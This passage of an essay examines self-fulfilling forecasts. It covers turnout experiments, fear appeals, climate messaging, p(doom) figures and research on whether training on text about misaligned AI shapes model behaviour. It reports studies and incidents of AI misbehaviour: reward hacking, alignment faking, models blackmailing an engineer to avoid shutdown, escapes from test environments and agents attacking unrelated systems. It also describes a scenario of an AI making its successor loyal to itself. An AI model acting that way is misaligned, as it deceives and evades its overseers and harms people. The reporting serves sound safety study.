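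About 93% of participants said they would vote, regardless of which figures they had read. They didn't have to act on that answer, so the second experiment charged people to vote. Westwood and colleagues recruited 1,171 people for a five-round game and gave each $15. In each round, a player joined one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote for it. The player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a forecast of their team's share of the vote and its chance of winning, which they thought came from a poll of the other players. The researchers had actually chosen both figures at random.

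Players voted less often as the stated chance of winning moved away from 50%. A chance 20 points from 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and a chance 40 points away lowered it by 6.9. The researchers detected no effect from the forecast share of the vote, though it varied over a much narrower range than the chance of winning. Players responded to the probabilities in the same way whether they did well or badly on a numeracy test.

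Winning instead of losing was worth $4, so a vote was worth its price only if it had more than a 25% chance of deciding the result. Players voted far more often than this rule would justify. They seem to have judged more loosely whether their vote might matter.

If people took precautions against a disaster in the way these players voted, they would take the most when the announced risk was 50% and fewer when it was near zero or near certainty. This fits Jaspers's view that confidence in peace and certainty of war are both dangerous. But the effect in the game was small. Raising the forecast from 50% to 90% lowered participation by about seven points, which is far from making people give up. Voting is also only loosely comparable to taking precautions, because a household that clears brush around its house protects itself whatever the neighbours do, while a single vote matters only if the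 result is close.

Lower turnout doesn't necessarily change who wins. In the game, the researchers found no sign that a forecast affected the leading team's players differently from the trailing team's. Suppose two candidates each have 1,000 supporters, 600 of whom would vote. If a forecast keeps 34 people on each side at home, the result is still a tie. If it keeps home only 34 supporters of the expected winner, that candidate's share falls from 50% to 48.5%, and the candidate loses partly because of the forecast.

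Westwood and colleagues argue that the effect may have been stronger among Democrats in 2016. The websites that published forecasts had mostly left-leaning audiences, and more than 30% of Democrats in a large national survey expected Clinton to win comfortably. She lost Michigan by only 0.2% and Wisconsin by 0.8%, so forecasts could have cost her the election, but the researchers acknowledged in *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper, “Projecting confidence”* that their work can't settle the question.

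Evidence from real elections also suggests that people vote less when the outcome looks settled. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. The effect was larger than in the game, perhaps because an exit poll comes close to announcing the result. Field experiments in the United States found that telling people a race was close raised turnout when callers reached them by telephone, but not when the message came on a postcard, possibly because many people didn't notice the postcard.

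A forecasting error in 2018 showed how quickly a wrong figure can affect other people's estimates. On the night of the congressional elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. The Republicans' odds on a betting market rose above 50%, and interest rates on US government bonds briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Traders could see the same early counts, so the forecast may not have caused all of the movement.

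### Fear appeals

Forecasts of catastrophe are meant to be frightening, and psychologists have studied frightening messages, which they call "fear appeals", for decades, mostly in health campaigns. Their experiments usually compare a more alarming message with a milder one or with none. They rarely vary a stated probability, so they show whether alarm changes people's behaviour but not whether a 40% risk changes it more than a 20% risk.

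The best-known summary is *Appealing to Fear*, a 2015 paper in which Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers covering 248 separate samples and about 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by a modest 0.29 standard deviations. At that size, a person who sees the frightening message will score higher on such a measure than a person who doesn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

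Fear appeals worked better when they included advice on what people could do about the danger. They also worked better when the recommended behavior was a single action, such as getting a vaccination, than when it was a lasting change of habits. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals generally backfired.

A common theory of why advice helps is the "extended parallel process model", and *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of warnings about alcohol, starts from it. According to the model, people who receive a frightening message may take steps to avert the threat ("danger control") or deal with the unpleasant feeling instead, for example by resisting the message ("fear control"). An earlier meta-analysis by Kim Witte and Mike Allen fits this theory. *Misinformation lingers in memory* summarises it as showing that fear appeals can change behaviour,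 at least as long as people believe they can protect themselves.

This is a reason not to announce a catastrophe as inevitable. Residents who are told that a levee will fail whatever anyone does can only try to control their fear. Telling them that the risk is 60%, and that 5,000 sandbags would halve it, gives them something to do. Dupuy himself reported a similar finding about communities at risk.

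*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a continuing, decades-old dispute in which opponents of fear appeals argue that frightening messages trigger defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. Fear appeals have backfired in some experiments, even though their average effect is positive. When Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed parents images of children sick with vaccine-preventable diseases, the images strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

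There is less evidence on how frightening messages affect behaviour than on how they affect attitudes and intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes towards vaccination and, to a lesser extent, intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the articles measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, people saw a flipchart about tetanus with or without a frightening message, and the two groups were equally likely to get the vaccine.

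An experiment that measures only people's intentions can overstate how much a warning reduces the risk. Suppose a flood warning raises the share of residents who intend to fill sandbags from 30% to 50%, but only a quarter of those who intend to do so follow through. The share who fill sandbags then rises by only five percentage points, from 7.5% to 12.5%.

### Gloomy messages about the climate

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), by Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues, reports the largest experiment on warnings of a global danger. The researchers tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries and measured beliefs, policy support and behaviour separately. One intervention used alarming facts about climate change to provoke negative emotions. Others made its effects seem closer to home or asked people to write a letter to someone in a future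 generation.

To measure effortful behaviour, the researchers offered participants a tedious task of checking numbers, and paid for the planting of real trees according to how much of it each person completed. The most effective intervention was different for each outcome:

| What researchers measured | Most effective intervention | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making its effects seem closer | 2.3% |
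| Support for climate policies | Writing to someone in a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Inducing negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Work on the tree-planting task | None | None |

The gloomy message was the best at getting people to share information, but it and several other interventions led people to plant fewer trees. Participants may have been discouraged, or they may have been tired from spending time on the intervention before the tree-planting task.

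These results suggest that an alarming forecast may spread widely without changing the danger much. Sharing the forecast could still help if it eventually reaches people with the power to act. But a forecaster who judged her influence by how many people repeated her warning would probably overestimate it.

The tree-planting task measured only a few minutes of effort soon after a single message, whereas real climate warnings reach people repeatedly over years and may influence how they vote or what they buy. The experiment also can't show whether governments respond as individuals do, and governments make most of the decisions that affect a global catastrophe.

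### Warnings about AI

Some critics of AI forecasts fear that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in 2025. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

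The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group was considerably more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that each new worry replaces an old one, at least shortly after people read a headline. They are much weaker evidence about how newspapers or legislators use their limited time, because people answering a survey can worry about everything at once.

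The experiments show that forecasts of AI catastrophe can change what people worry about, which is only the first step in the response function. They don't show whether worried people then do anything that changes the risk. They also varied the story in the headlines rather than a stated probability. To learn what an announced p(doom) does, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear that an expert puts the risk at 1%, 10% or 50%, and then observe whether they give money, write to a politician or turn down a job. No such experiment on AI risk seems to have been published yet.

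The evidence is mixed on whether announcing a higher risk would lead people to do more about it. The fear-appeal studies suggest that a higher figure would produce more concern, and perhaps more action if people also heard what they could do. But in the election game, people did less as the stated chance rose from 50% to 90%. Both could be true if action rises as the announced risk goes from 1% to 50% and falls as it approaches certainty.

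### How a prediction could influence an AI model

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and behave well, a stage called post-training. After pretraining alone, a model told that it is an AI assistant tends to continue the text as an AI assistant in its training data would. If most of the AI systems in those data deceive their makers, the model is more likely to produce deceptive text.

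In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that training AI on warnings about AI could make those warnings self-fulfilling. An AI is "misaligned" if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Turner suggested that training a powerful model on a blog post about how powerful models will have bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt such goals. The proposed mechanism requires only that the model reproduce a pattern in its data, whereas Merton's depositors withdrew their money because they had good reason to fear for it.

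Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had already published some evidence for this in a study titled *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. A reader of Turner's essay later pointed to Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models, which describes strange behaviour inspired by the company's own paper about models that fake good behaviour.

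Turner told Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical". He wanted researchers to first measure the effect in existing models, then compare remedies on a small scale, and only then have a large company try them.

### The pretraining experiment

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a direct test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several models with the same design, changing only the text about AI in the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

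The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For a second, they used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other non-human intelligences. This removed about 9% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining, and the researchers replaced them with other text. They trained the third and fourth models on ordinary web text plus artificial documents making up about 1% of the total. These documents described AI systems misbehaving for one model and behaving well in difficult situations for the other.

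Other AI models had written these documents as research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and plot summaries. Many of the situations came from published discussions of AI risk, such as *AI 2027*, a forecast in which an AI system secretly makes its successor loyal to itself. The researchers used this passage to generate a question in which the model must design its own successor and choose between loyalty to its developers' goals and loyalty to its own.

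The full test had 4,174 questions of this kind, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of them, which came from articles and podcasts. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents for them, to see whether any effect would spread. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned answer this often:

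| Text about AI in the training data | Questions from articles | Questions from the textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the answers. Examples of good behavior had a very large effect on both sets of questions, while examples of bad behavior raised the rate of misaligned answers by only six percentage points on the questions they matched and had no effect on the others. A model answering at random would choose the misaligned option half the time, so a rate of 51% doesn't show much of a tendency to misbehave.

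Removing the discussion of AI lowered misaligned answers by 14 to 18 points, which is better evidence that ordinary web text does some harm. But the filter removed almost everything about AI, including news, fiction and technical papers, so the result can't show how much of the harm came from predictions of catastrophe.

#### What survived later training

The benefit of good examples persisted after the researchers gave all four models the same post-training. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had seen extra good examples chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

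The harm from bad examples did not survive post-training. Afterwards, the model trained on extra text about misbehaving AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour may make a model easier to train out of it. But when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the increase in misaligned answers remained after post-training.

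The December 2025 draft of *Alignment Pretraining* had reported a stronger effect, with bad examples raising misaligned answers from 41% to 61%. The researchers had added those examples only late in pretraining, when text has more influence, according to the final paper. The draft also claimed that models return to the tendencies they learned in pretraining if developers later train them on harmless material such as coding questions. That result disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with far more data, and they wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

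Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are a weakness. Choosing between two written answers is very different from working for hours with access to real computer systems, which models of this size cannot do. The researchers also trained each model only once because of the cost, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary by chance.

### Whether forecasters should keep quiet

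Turner wrote that pessimists about AI should keep sharing their opinions, even if predictions of AI catastrophe help to cause it. He argued that the pessimists' silence would make little difference among the trillions of tokens in the training data. He made these points in a note he added to his essay after a reader brought up the idea that forecasters should stop publishing such predictions.

AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, agrees. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* calls anything its members write a drop in the ocean, and argues that the good done by getting people to think about the future of AI far outweighs any harm from one extra text. The group has an interest in this conclusion, but a rough calculation supports it.

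Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of text about misbehaving AI to models' training data, equivalent to about four million 1,000-word articles. This raised the rate of misaligned answers by six points on the matching questions. If the effect grows in proportion to the amount of text, a thousand new articles would raise the rate by less than 0.002 points. The draft reported a larger effect, 20 points from about 300,000 articles' worth of text, which would put the increase from a thousand articles at less than 0.1 points. The largest models train on far more text than these did, which would dilute the articles further.

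The calculation shows that a single forecaster has little to gain by keeping quiet. The problem may still be important, because all the articles together can have a large effect even if the effect of each one is negligible.

AI developers are better placed than banks to deal with self-fulfilling forecasts because they choose their models' training data. They can leave out forecasts of AI catastrophe while the public goes on reading them. A bank can't keep its depositors from hearing a public forecast that it might fail.

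Filtering may make a model less useful for preventing AI failures, because it removes information about how such failures happen. Adding good examples avoids this problem, since many of them teach the model about the danger by describing an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. Adding them also worked better than filtering in the experiment.

A commenter on Turner's essay also argued against regretting the warnings. If training on unfiltered human text is dangerous, the commenter reasoned, developers need to know, and they can find out only if people discuss it. The warnings would have been a mistake only if human text were safe apart from stories and predictions about misaligned AI. Even then, it would be too late to keep such stories out of human text, because *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which features a murderous computer, already exists.

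### Later tests on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeated part of the experiment in March 2026 on a larger and more capable model, similar to the company's o4-mini. After pretraining, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI and another on 230,000 about misbehaving AI. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through the company's training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training that could have hidden the effect.

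On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller, and they mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy that had seen neither. In tests where the models carried out tasks on their own, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

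OpenAI's researchers suggest that any text about misalignment, good or bad, may make the subject more prominent and so make good behaviour easier to learn later. If so, some warnings about AI would be self-defeating. The researchers call the results preliminary and say that more text, different text or text introduced at an earlier stage might have had more effect.

Anthropic's results were more favourable to Turner's idea. In 2025 the company had reported that models from several developers would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional test scenario to avoid being shut down. For *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and the improvement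 persisted through further training.

The company blamed the original behaviour on internet text that portrays AI as evil (Euronews, 2026). Kutasov and colleagues' evidence for this is indirect. They think Claude's safety training had covered ordinary conversations but not situations in which it acts on its own, so it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a different name. But the success of training on positive stories about AI doesn't prove that negative ones caused the problem. Training Claude to advise people on their ethical dilemmas worked even better, although it included no stories about AI.

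Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a possible reason why some of these experiments work and others don't. They trained models to choose ships for trading voyages. They first gave some models 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and gave others documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

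When the two motives later conflicted, models that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the practice stage after changing 164 of the examples (2%) to favour profit. Models that had read the same documents now followed the charter only 13% of the time. Their knowledge of its rules was just as good, and they still endorsed it when asked. Like the participants in the climate experiment, they could express an attitude that didn't match their behaviour.

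Text about how AI behaves seems to matter most where later training doesn't address the behavior, and a small number of direct examples can override the text's influence. This fits Anthropic's results, where later training pushed in the same direction as the stories. It also suggests that neither gloomy predictions nor cheerful stories will determine how a model behaves if its developers train it thoroughly for the situations it will face. However, the setting was artificial, and Baines and colleagues note that leading companies may use better methods than theirs.

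*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a self-described speculative post, argues that a very capable model might come to mistrust its makers after recognising that they had produced cheerful stories to influence it. No experiment has yet shown this, and small models would not be a good test.

### Stated probabilities and descriptions of behaviour

None of these experiments on AI models tested the effect of a numerical forecast. The documents Tice and colleagues added describe an AI in a particular situation, the action it takes and its reasons. A sentence such as "there is a 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction" contains no situation, action or reason for a model to imitate, and changing 20% to 2% would not add any.

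Baines and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they replaced the documents' examples of models following two of the charter's rules with general descriptions of models that follow them, the documents did less to make models follow those rules. If a general description of behaviour has less influence than an example, a bare probability of catastrophe probably has even less.

When a forecaster publishes p(doom) with a detailed story of how an AI deceives its makers, the probability and the story may therefore have different effects. Both may influence the people who read them, but a model could imitate only the story. To separate the two effects in models, researchers could train copies of one model on the same articles with different probabilities, and further copies on articles with the same probability but different stories.

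## Announced p(doom) figures and their effects

A bare probability of catastrophe gives a language model little to imitate, but people can react to one. Most of the best-known figures for AI lie between 10% and 25%. Two articles from September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, report most of those in this table:

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Date |
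|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI researcher | 10% to 20% | AI causes human extinction | 2023 or later |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | 2025 |
| Evan Hubinger, head of Anthropic's Alignment Science team | more than 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | 8 September 2026 |
| Elon Musk, co-founder of OpenAI | up to 20% | "Doom", not defined further | undated |
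| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", not defined further | undated |

Some details in the table are not settled. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, dates Hinton's figure to May 2023, when he left Google, and describes the outcome as catastrophe, not extinction. Axios presents the same figure as more recent. For Amodei, Axios also gives 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome", which people might survive.

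Only Hubinger's figure has both a definite outcome and a deadline. He also limited what it covers. According to GDN Online, he called the risk from existing models low and said he was worried about AI that might soon improve itself.

### Whether the figures allow for their own effect

Reports of the figures in the table usually don't state whether each one is the risk if the forecast had not been announced or the risk that remains after people have heard the warning. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. His estimate therefore sounds like a forecast of the risk if companies stay on their present course. If his warning led them to change course, the risk could fall below 10% without showing that he had misjudged it.

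His claim of "more than 10%" could stay correct even if people reacted to warnings. For example, it would be correct if the risk were 30% without any warnings and 12% after people had responded to them. Such a reaction could make an exact figure wrong, but a lower limit gives people less information.

Amodei's 25% figure is harder to interpret. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, and writes that the right choices could make the risks very small. The figure must therefore either be conditional on people carrying on roughly as they were in 2025 or be an average over good and bad choices.

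Suppose he thought the risk was 2% with good choices and 40% with bad ones. His 25% estimate would then imply about a 40% chance of good choices. If his warnings raised that chance to 60%, the risk would fall to about 17%. The 25% estimate therefore accounts for the effect of his warnings only if the 40% chance of good choices already includes it.

Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates p(doom) is making a "wild guess" based on gut feeling. That feeling may include some sense of how the world will respond, but nobody can separate that part from the rest.

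The essay *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives its writer's p(doom) as about 80%. The remaining 20% comes mostly from the chance that the US government stops everyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. The estimate therefore includes a possible government response, but it doesn't specify how much of that response public warnings about AI would cause.

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI will take over the work of human AI researchers in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. A large deliberate slowdown would therefore not refute the forecast.

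### The charge of fatalism

Critics of p(doom) object that the figure hides how much depends on people's choices. A 20% chance of doom sounds like a measured fact of nature, such as the half-life of uranium. Listeners may conclude that the outcome is a matter of luck, which gives them no reason to act.

Suppose one researcher thinks the risk of catastrophe is 25% whatever governments do. Another thinks it is 2% if governments act well and 40% if they don't, and gives them a 40% chance of acting well. Both announce 25%. The second has a strong reason to campaign for better policy and the first has none, but their audience can't tell from the figure which view each one holds.

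A low p(doom) figure can also mislead people. Someone may announce 5% because she expects governments to be very careful, while her listeners conclude that such care is unnecessary. If governments then relax, they remove the reason for her optimism, much as mediators undermine a forecast of peace if they go home because of it.

The problem is worst when the speakers can affect the outcome. A chief executive who predicts that rival companies will never slow down also reveals that she doesn't intend to slow down either. Her rivals hear this and keep going, which confirms her prediction. The two governments in Merton's example brought on their war in the same way.

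A frightening probability can also move people to act. Axios compares p(doom) to a hypothetical warning from Boeing's head of safety that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers who heard that would demand that the company ground the aircraft, because they know it can. With AI, it is less obvious who could act, or how. A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that the latest warnings left the public anxious and unsure what to do next. Studies of frightening health messages support both observations, since the messages worked better when they included advice.

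Someone can also give a probability of catastrophe and still try to prevent it. A surgeon can think an operation has a 10% chance of killing the patient and still do her best, and she assumes that she will when she estimates the 10%. The fatalism objection is about what listeners infer from the figure, and nobody seems to have measured that for p(doom).

### Small influence and the claim that the reaction is already counted

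People who announce a p(doom) often say they can ignore their own influence on the outcome because it is tiny. Most of them do have little influence individually, but many announcements together could affect the outcome, and figures that ignore this combined effect could be wrong.

Suppose 1,000 researchers have equal influence. The risk is 20% if they all stay silent. If the average of their announced figures is a, counting silence as zero, the risk becomes

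R(a) = 0.2 − 0.5a

If all 1,000 researchers announce 20%, the risk falls to 10%. If one of them had stayed silent, the average would have been 0.02 percentage points lower and the risk 0.01 points higher. Each researcher is right that her own influence is negligible, yet they have all announced twice the actual risk. Their forecast would be accurate if they all announced about 13.3%.

The researchers can make this mistake without coordinating, since each only has to leave out the effect of all the others. They also read one another's figures, so one who privately thinks the probability is 5% may say 10% because people she respects do. This can make a shared error look like independent agreement.

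Another reply is that the figure already reflects the reaction. People often take their own future behaviour into account when they make a prediction. For example, a man who says there is almost no chance he will shout in the library has allowed for not wanting to.

Someone who publicly announces 20%, and says she has allowed for all the effects of her announcement, is claiming that 20% is a fixed point, so that R(0.2) = 0.2. In the example the only fixed point is 13.3%. To find it she would have to know both how strongly people respond and what the other 999 researchers will announce, so her claim is much stronger than it sounds. If she expected all of them to announce 20%, she would announce 10%. If they all reasoned this way and announced 10%, the actual risk would be 15%.

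Even specialists find the response hard to predict. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, discussed on a Lawfare podcast why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the project's published plan for delaying superintelligence.

### Whether the figure reveals disagreements that matter

*In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that asking for someone's number is a quick way to find out what to discuss with them. In the essay's example, a conversation with an AI company employee who says less than 1% would cover the basic case for worrying, while a conversation with one who says 80% could skip that and cover what someone in such a job ought to do.

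This works for answers that are very far apart, but poorly for closer ones such as 10% and 25%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, and no choice of definition is likely to reconcile his view with Yampolskiy's 99.99%. The two engineers in the river town, however, agreed about everything and could still announce 60% and 40%, because only one of them took the town's response into account.

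Hinton's reported estimates have a similar weakness. The essay gives his estimate as more than 50%, but Axios gives 10% to 20%. Someone who heard only one figure could badly misjudge how worried he is. The essay treats the number as a way to start a conversation about reasons, and doesn't present p(doom) as a concept particularly worth spreading.

### The warnings of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems, as PBS reported. In July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development.

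On Tuesday 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

Coxon gave no probability, but Hubinger gave one when he publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, who said that concern among employees generally rose with seniority. A fourth Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

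Coxon's post had over 115 million views by the next day and over 150 million by 10 September. X counts views, not people, so the audience was smaller, but still far larger than for similar earlier warnings. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million in its first two days.

Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument was better than theirs, and offers two other explanations. Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year, so many were ready to hear bad news about AI. In one survey, 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. The post may also have set off an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is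 not evidence that Coxon was right or wrong.

The contrast with Sharma's post also weakens the reply that one speaker's influence is tiny. That is usually true, but occasionally one post reaches a hundred times as many people as another that makes much the same point, and nobody can predict which post will.

#### The political response

Politicians reacted within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence and arranged a briefing for senators. A former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act urgently. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reported that a growing number of lawmakers wanted new rules.

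According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026), Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked the Speaker of the House to call a special session on AI. President Trump said he was worried about what would happen if the United States lost the AI race, not about extinction.

The warnings very probably prompted many of these statements, since politicians from both parties were suddenly talking about extinction. The effect of Hubinger's number is much harder to determine. Hubinger, who holds a senior position at Anthropic, confirmed the story in his reply, which might have had the same effect if he had written "a serious chance" instead of "more than 10%". Legislators do hear such numbers, though. On 9 September, TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) reported that Cruz was repeating a figure he had heard from Musk.

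#### The suspicion of marketing

Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that some investors thought could reach $2 trillion. Critics suspected that the warnings were meant to make its products look powerful or invite regulation that would protect the largest companies from competition. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that Republicans in Washington were dismissing the warnings as a money grab two weeks later.

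Coxon had a good answer. He told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but his post had attacked OpenAI too. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, so this answer doesn't apply to him. But announcing that your employer has no plan for controlling its future products could also put off investors.

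A speaker with a financial motive can still be right about the danger. But politicians who think a forecast is advertising will do less about it, as happened with the banks that only partly believed a warning and took half the precautions.

### Amodei's essays and the training delay

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that places the essay "just days after" the resignation. The timing alone does not show that the post caused the essay.

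Amodei gave two other reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He wrote that he had become convinced over several months, and Anthropic co-founders had already signed the July statement.

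Coxon, too, told Axios that the recent security incidents had made the danger evident. The same events may therefore have led both men to speak, in which case the essay could have appeared without the post. The post could still have affected the essay's timing or wording. Drafts or messages from before 8 September might show whether it did.

Other company leaders said similar things. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that week that the company was willing to slow down, and by 14 September *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) was describing a growing movement. Such statements can be partly self-fulfilling, because a company that fears losing ground to its rivals has less reason to race if they publicly say they would slow down too.

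The White House took a different approach. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Trump and six AI companies agreed on 29 September to a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei was more positive, noting that the accord recommended letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, as he had proposed. He also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents.

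On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security, and needed time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no actual or suspected incident had caused the delay.

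Anthropic announced the training delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The timing counts a little against the theory that its warnings are marketing, since a company that warned of danger only to sell its shares would have less reason to hold back a product afterwards. But if the delay costs the company little, it might also be publicity.

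Public pressure and the concerns of Anthropic's own staff may have influenced the decision, though Amodei mentioned neither as a reason. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it, and at other times is forced to in ways that are not obvious. It is therefore plausible that the September warnings contributed to the November delay, but the evidence is little more than the order of events.

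#### How much the delay changes

A day later, the AI Futures Project used its model to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

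Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that the wait would matter more if the company kept it up while AI took over AI research, postponing the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. Both estimated delays are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

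These are estimates of dates, not risk. Suppose a year's delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, and shorter delays would help in proportion. Three days would then cut it by about 0.04 percentage points. But Anthropic's stated aim was to make one model safer and harder to steal. If six weeks of extra work prevented a theft or a serious failure, the benefit could be much larger than that of the delay alone.

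### How warnings attract builders

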